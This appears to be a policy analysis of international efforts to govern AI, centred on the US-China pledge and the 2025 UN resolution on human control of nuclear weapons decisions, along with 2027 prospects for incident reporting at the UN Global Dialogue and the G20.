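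The agreement between the United States and China worked better than the UN norms for a while, partly because the United States could threaten a specific penalty for a specific act. The United States gave up almost nothing, since it said it already did not steal secrets for its companies. China gained little from the agreement beyond avoiding sanctions, so it had less reason to comply once relations worsened and the United States was imposing tariffs for other reasons.

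### Human control over nuclear weapons

In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi promised to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the first AI commitment between the United States and China that the General Assembly has taken up. In October 2025, Mexico and five other states without nuclear weapons proposed a resolution on the subject. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes the American and Chinese promise and urges other countries to make similar ones. It demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems and asks nuclear powers to publish policies putting this into practice.

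The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No state with nuclear weapons voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

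The nuclear powers gave different reasons:

- The United States, Britain and France said the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, they repeated their commitment to human control.
- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had done so among themselves, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from a Singapore research school.
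- China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, by the same account.
- Pakistan said the text covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how nuclear powers manage their systems.

The complaint about benefits has some basis. The resolution mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, while the United States, China and Russia all see uses for AI in early warning and in advising commanders. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by two Indian analysts, notes that more accurate warning systems could reduce false alarms. The resolution is also broader than the Lima promise, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep that promise while letting an AI system classify incoming missiles and draft the response, as long as a person gave the final order.

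Yet the wording that the three Western powers repeated covers every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which is about as broad as the resolution. Their own policies seem to allow them to accept most of the resolution. The Indian analysts think the nuclear powers wanted to avoid future commitments that might constrain them, and the evidence fits this explanation. Britain and France did not oppose a general resolution on military AI that the Assembly adopted the same day, so they objected to the nuclear text in particular. The United States opposed both. Reaching Critical Will reported that the United States had said in committee, about the general text, that trying to settle AI's future at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty".

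The sponsors also wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons. Zimbabwe (2025), explaining its support, said that human control was no licence to use nuclear weapons and that the goal was still to eliminate them. The resolution opens with the same point. A nuclear power can easily agree that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it cannot so easily agree to give them up. In 1963, by contrast, the Assembly welcomed what the two powers offered and asked them for no more.

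Since then, support for the principle has come mostly from countries that already held it. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants at the first UN meeting on military AI, in Geneva in June 2026, said that people must make nuclear decisions. India, which had abstained, agreed in October, telling the First Committee that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). On 4 December, at a conference in New York that the nuclear powers did not attend, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of those weapons (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026).

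Checking the promise would be difficult even if every nuclear power made it. RSIS notes that governments have yet to define human control and decide what counts as oversight, and foreign inspectors could hardly expect to read the software in a missile warning centre. Governments could start by publishing their policies, which others could then compare and question. PressAfrik's *Désarmement nucléaire* reports that the UN has also named 21 experts to study ways of verifying nuclear disarmament. They might eventually do for warheads what the seismologists did for the test ban, but they are not studying software. The United States voted against creating the group, saying in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) on nuclear texts that it shared the goal but objected to the cost.

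### When the handover worked

| Commitment | Where it began | Where it went next | How states can check it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons in orbit | American and Soviet statements, 1963 | General Assembly, then UN space committee | Tracking from the ground | Treaty, 1967 |
| No spread of nuclear weapons | General Assembly, 1961 | Two powers, 18-nation forum, IAEA | Inspections | Treaty, in force since 1970 |
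| No attacks on critical infrastructure | UN expert group, 2015 | General Assembly | Each victim's own evidence | Voluntary norm |
| No commercial hacking | United States and China, 2015 | G20 | Each victim's own evidence | Promise, later disputed |
| Human control of nuclear use | United States and China, 2024 | General Assembly | No known method | Resolution without a nuclear power's vote |

Where an agreement began made little difference. One of the two treaties began with the rivals and the other in the General Assembly, and the two promises about hacking were split the same way.

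In both successes, the two main powers had agreed on the substance before the larger forum finished the text, and both expected to be better off if more countries adopted the rule. Neither condition held for the UN's cyber norms, because the countries with the best hackers value being able to use those hackers. The 2025 nuclear resolution started from an agreement between two powers, but its sponsors widened it without winning either power's support.

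States could also detect a serious violation. They either already had the means, such as satellites, or gave the job to an agency that existed before the treaty. For AI, the most promising subject for detecting violations is an incident that harms another country, because that country can compare its own evidence with the notice it receives, whereas a broken promise to keep people in control would give other countries no such evidence.

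The NPT required a real sacrifice from countries outside the original bargain, and they accepted it in return for benefits written into the treaty. The space treaty hardly needed this further condition. A few historical cases cannot show which of these conditions is essential, and governments chose easier subjects for the treaties than for the norms. Still, a proposal that meets none of the conditions is likely to remain a principle.

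### The openings in 2027

The second Global Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, will lead the consultations on "common understandings", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The co-chairs of the first Dialogue reported that governments still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

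The Dialogue deals only with civilian AI, so it cannot take up the nuclear promise. PressAfrik reports that the United States considers the UN the wrong place to discuss military AI, but supporters of international rules plan to meet at a separate summit in Nairobi in April. Incident reporting is a better subject for New York. If Washington and Beijing have defined an incident for their own channel by May, the co-chairs could invite other governments to use the same definition, and the ITU or the network of safety institutes could turn it into a reporting format. Developing countries would have a reason to accept if the invitation included help setting up reporting offices. If the two powers have written nothing by then, the consultations will probably produce another general sentence.

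Britain's plan for the G20 is broader. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain will use its 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks on AI, and its beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and the EU, so it could bring the main AI powers together in a much smaller group than the General Assembly.

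Both leading powers could probably sign something under these headings. Xi says that AI should always remain under human control, and six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. But the G20 works by consensus and has no permanent staff, and its promise on commercial hacking shows that it can agree on a text quickly and then fail to act on it. South Korea is due to hold the presidency in 2028, and it could collect incident reports if the Compact asked for a common form by then. It would also help if Britain had its own rules to point to. But the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in December 2026. Triolo advised the reverse order for the incident channel, with governments first making their own companies report.

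UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but governments do not have to meet a deadline set by a Secretary-General. He leaves office at the end of that year without the treaty, as América TeVé's *Naciones en la ONU sobre robots asesinos con IA acuerdan más diálogos* notes, and states have given themselves until 2028 to develop an instrument.

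The new Secretary-General will have some practical influence, including over who joins the Scientific Panel when the first members' terms end in early 2029. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, which makes the appointment, so the United States and China can each veto anyone they distrust. A Secretary-General both have accepted could privately ask them for whatever definition of an incident they have agreed on, and pass it to the Dialogue's co-chairs before the delegates arrive in May.
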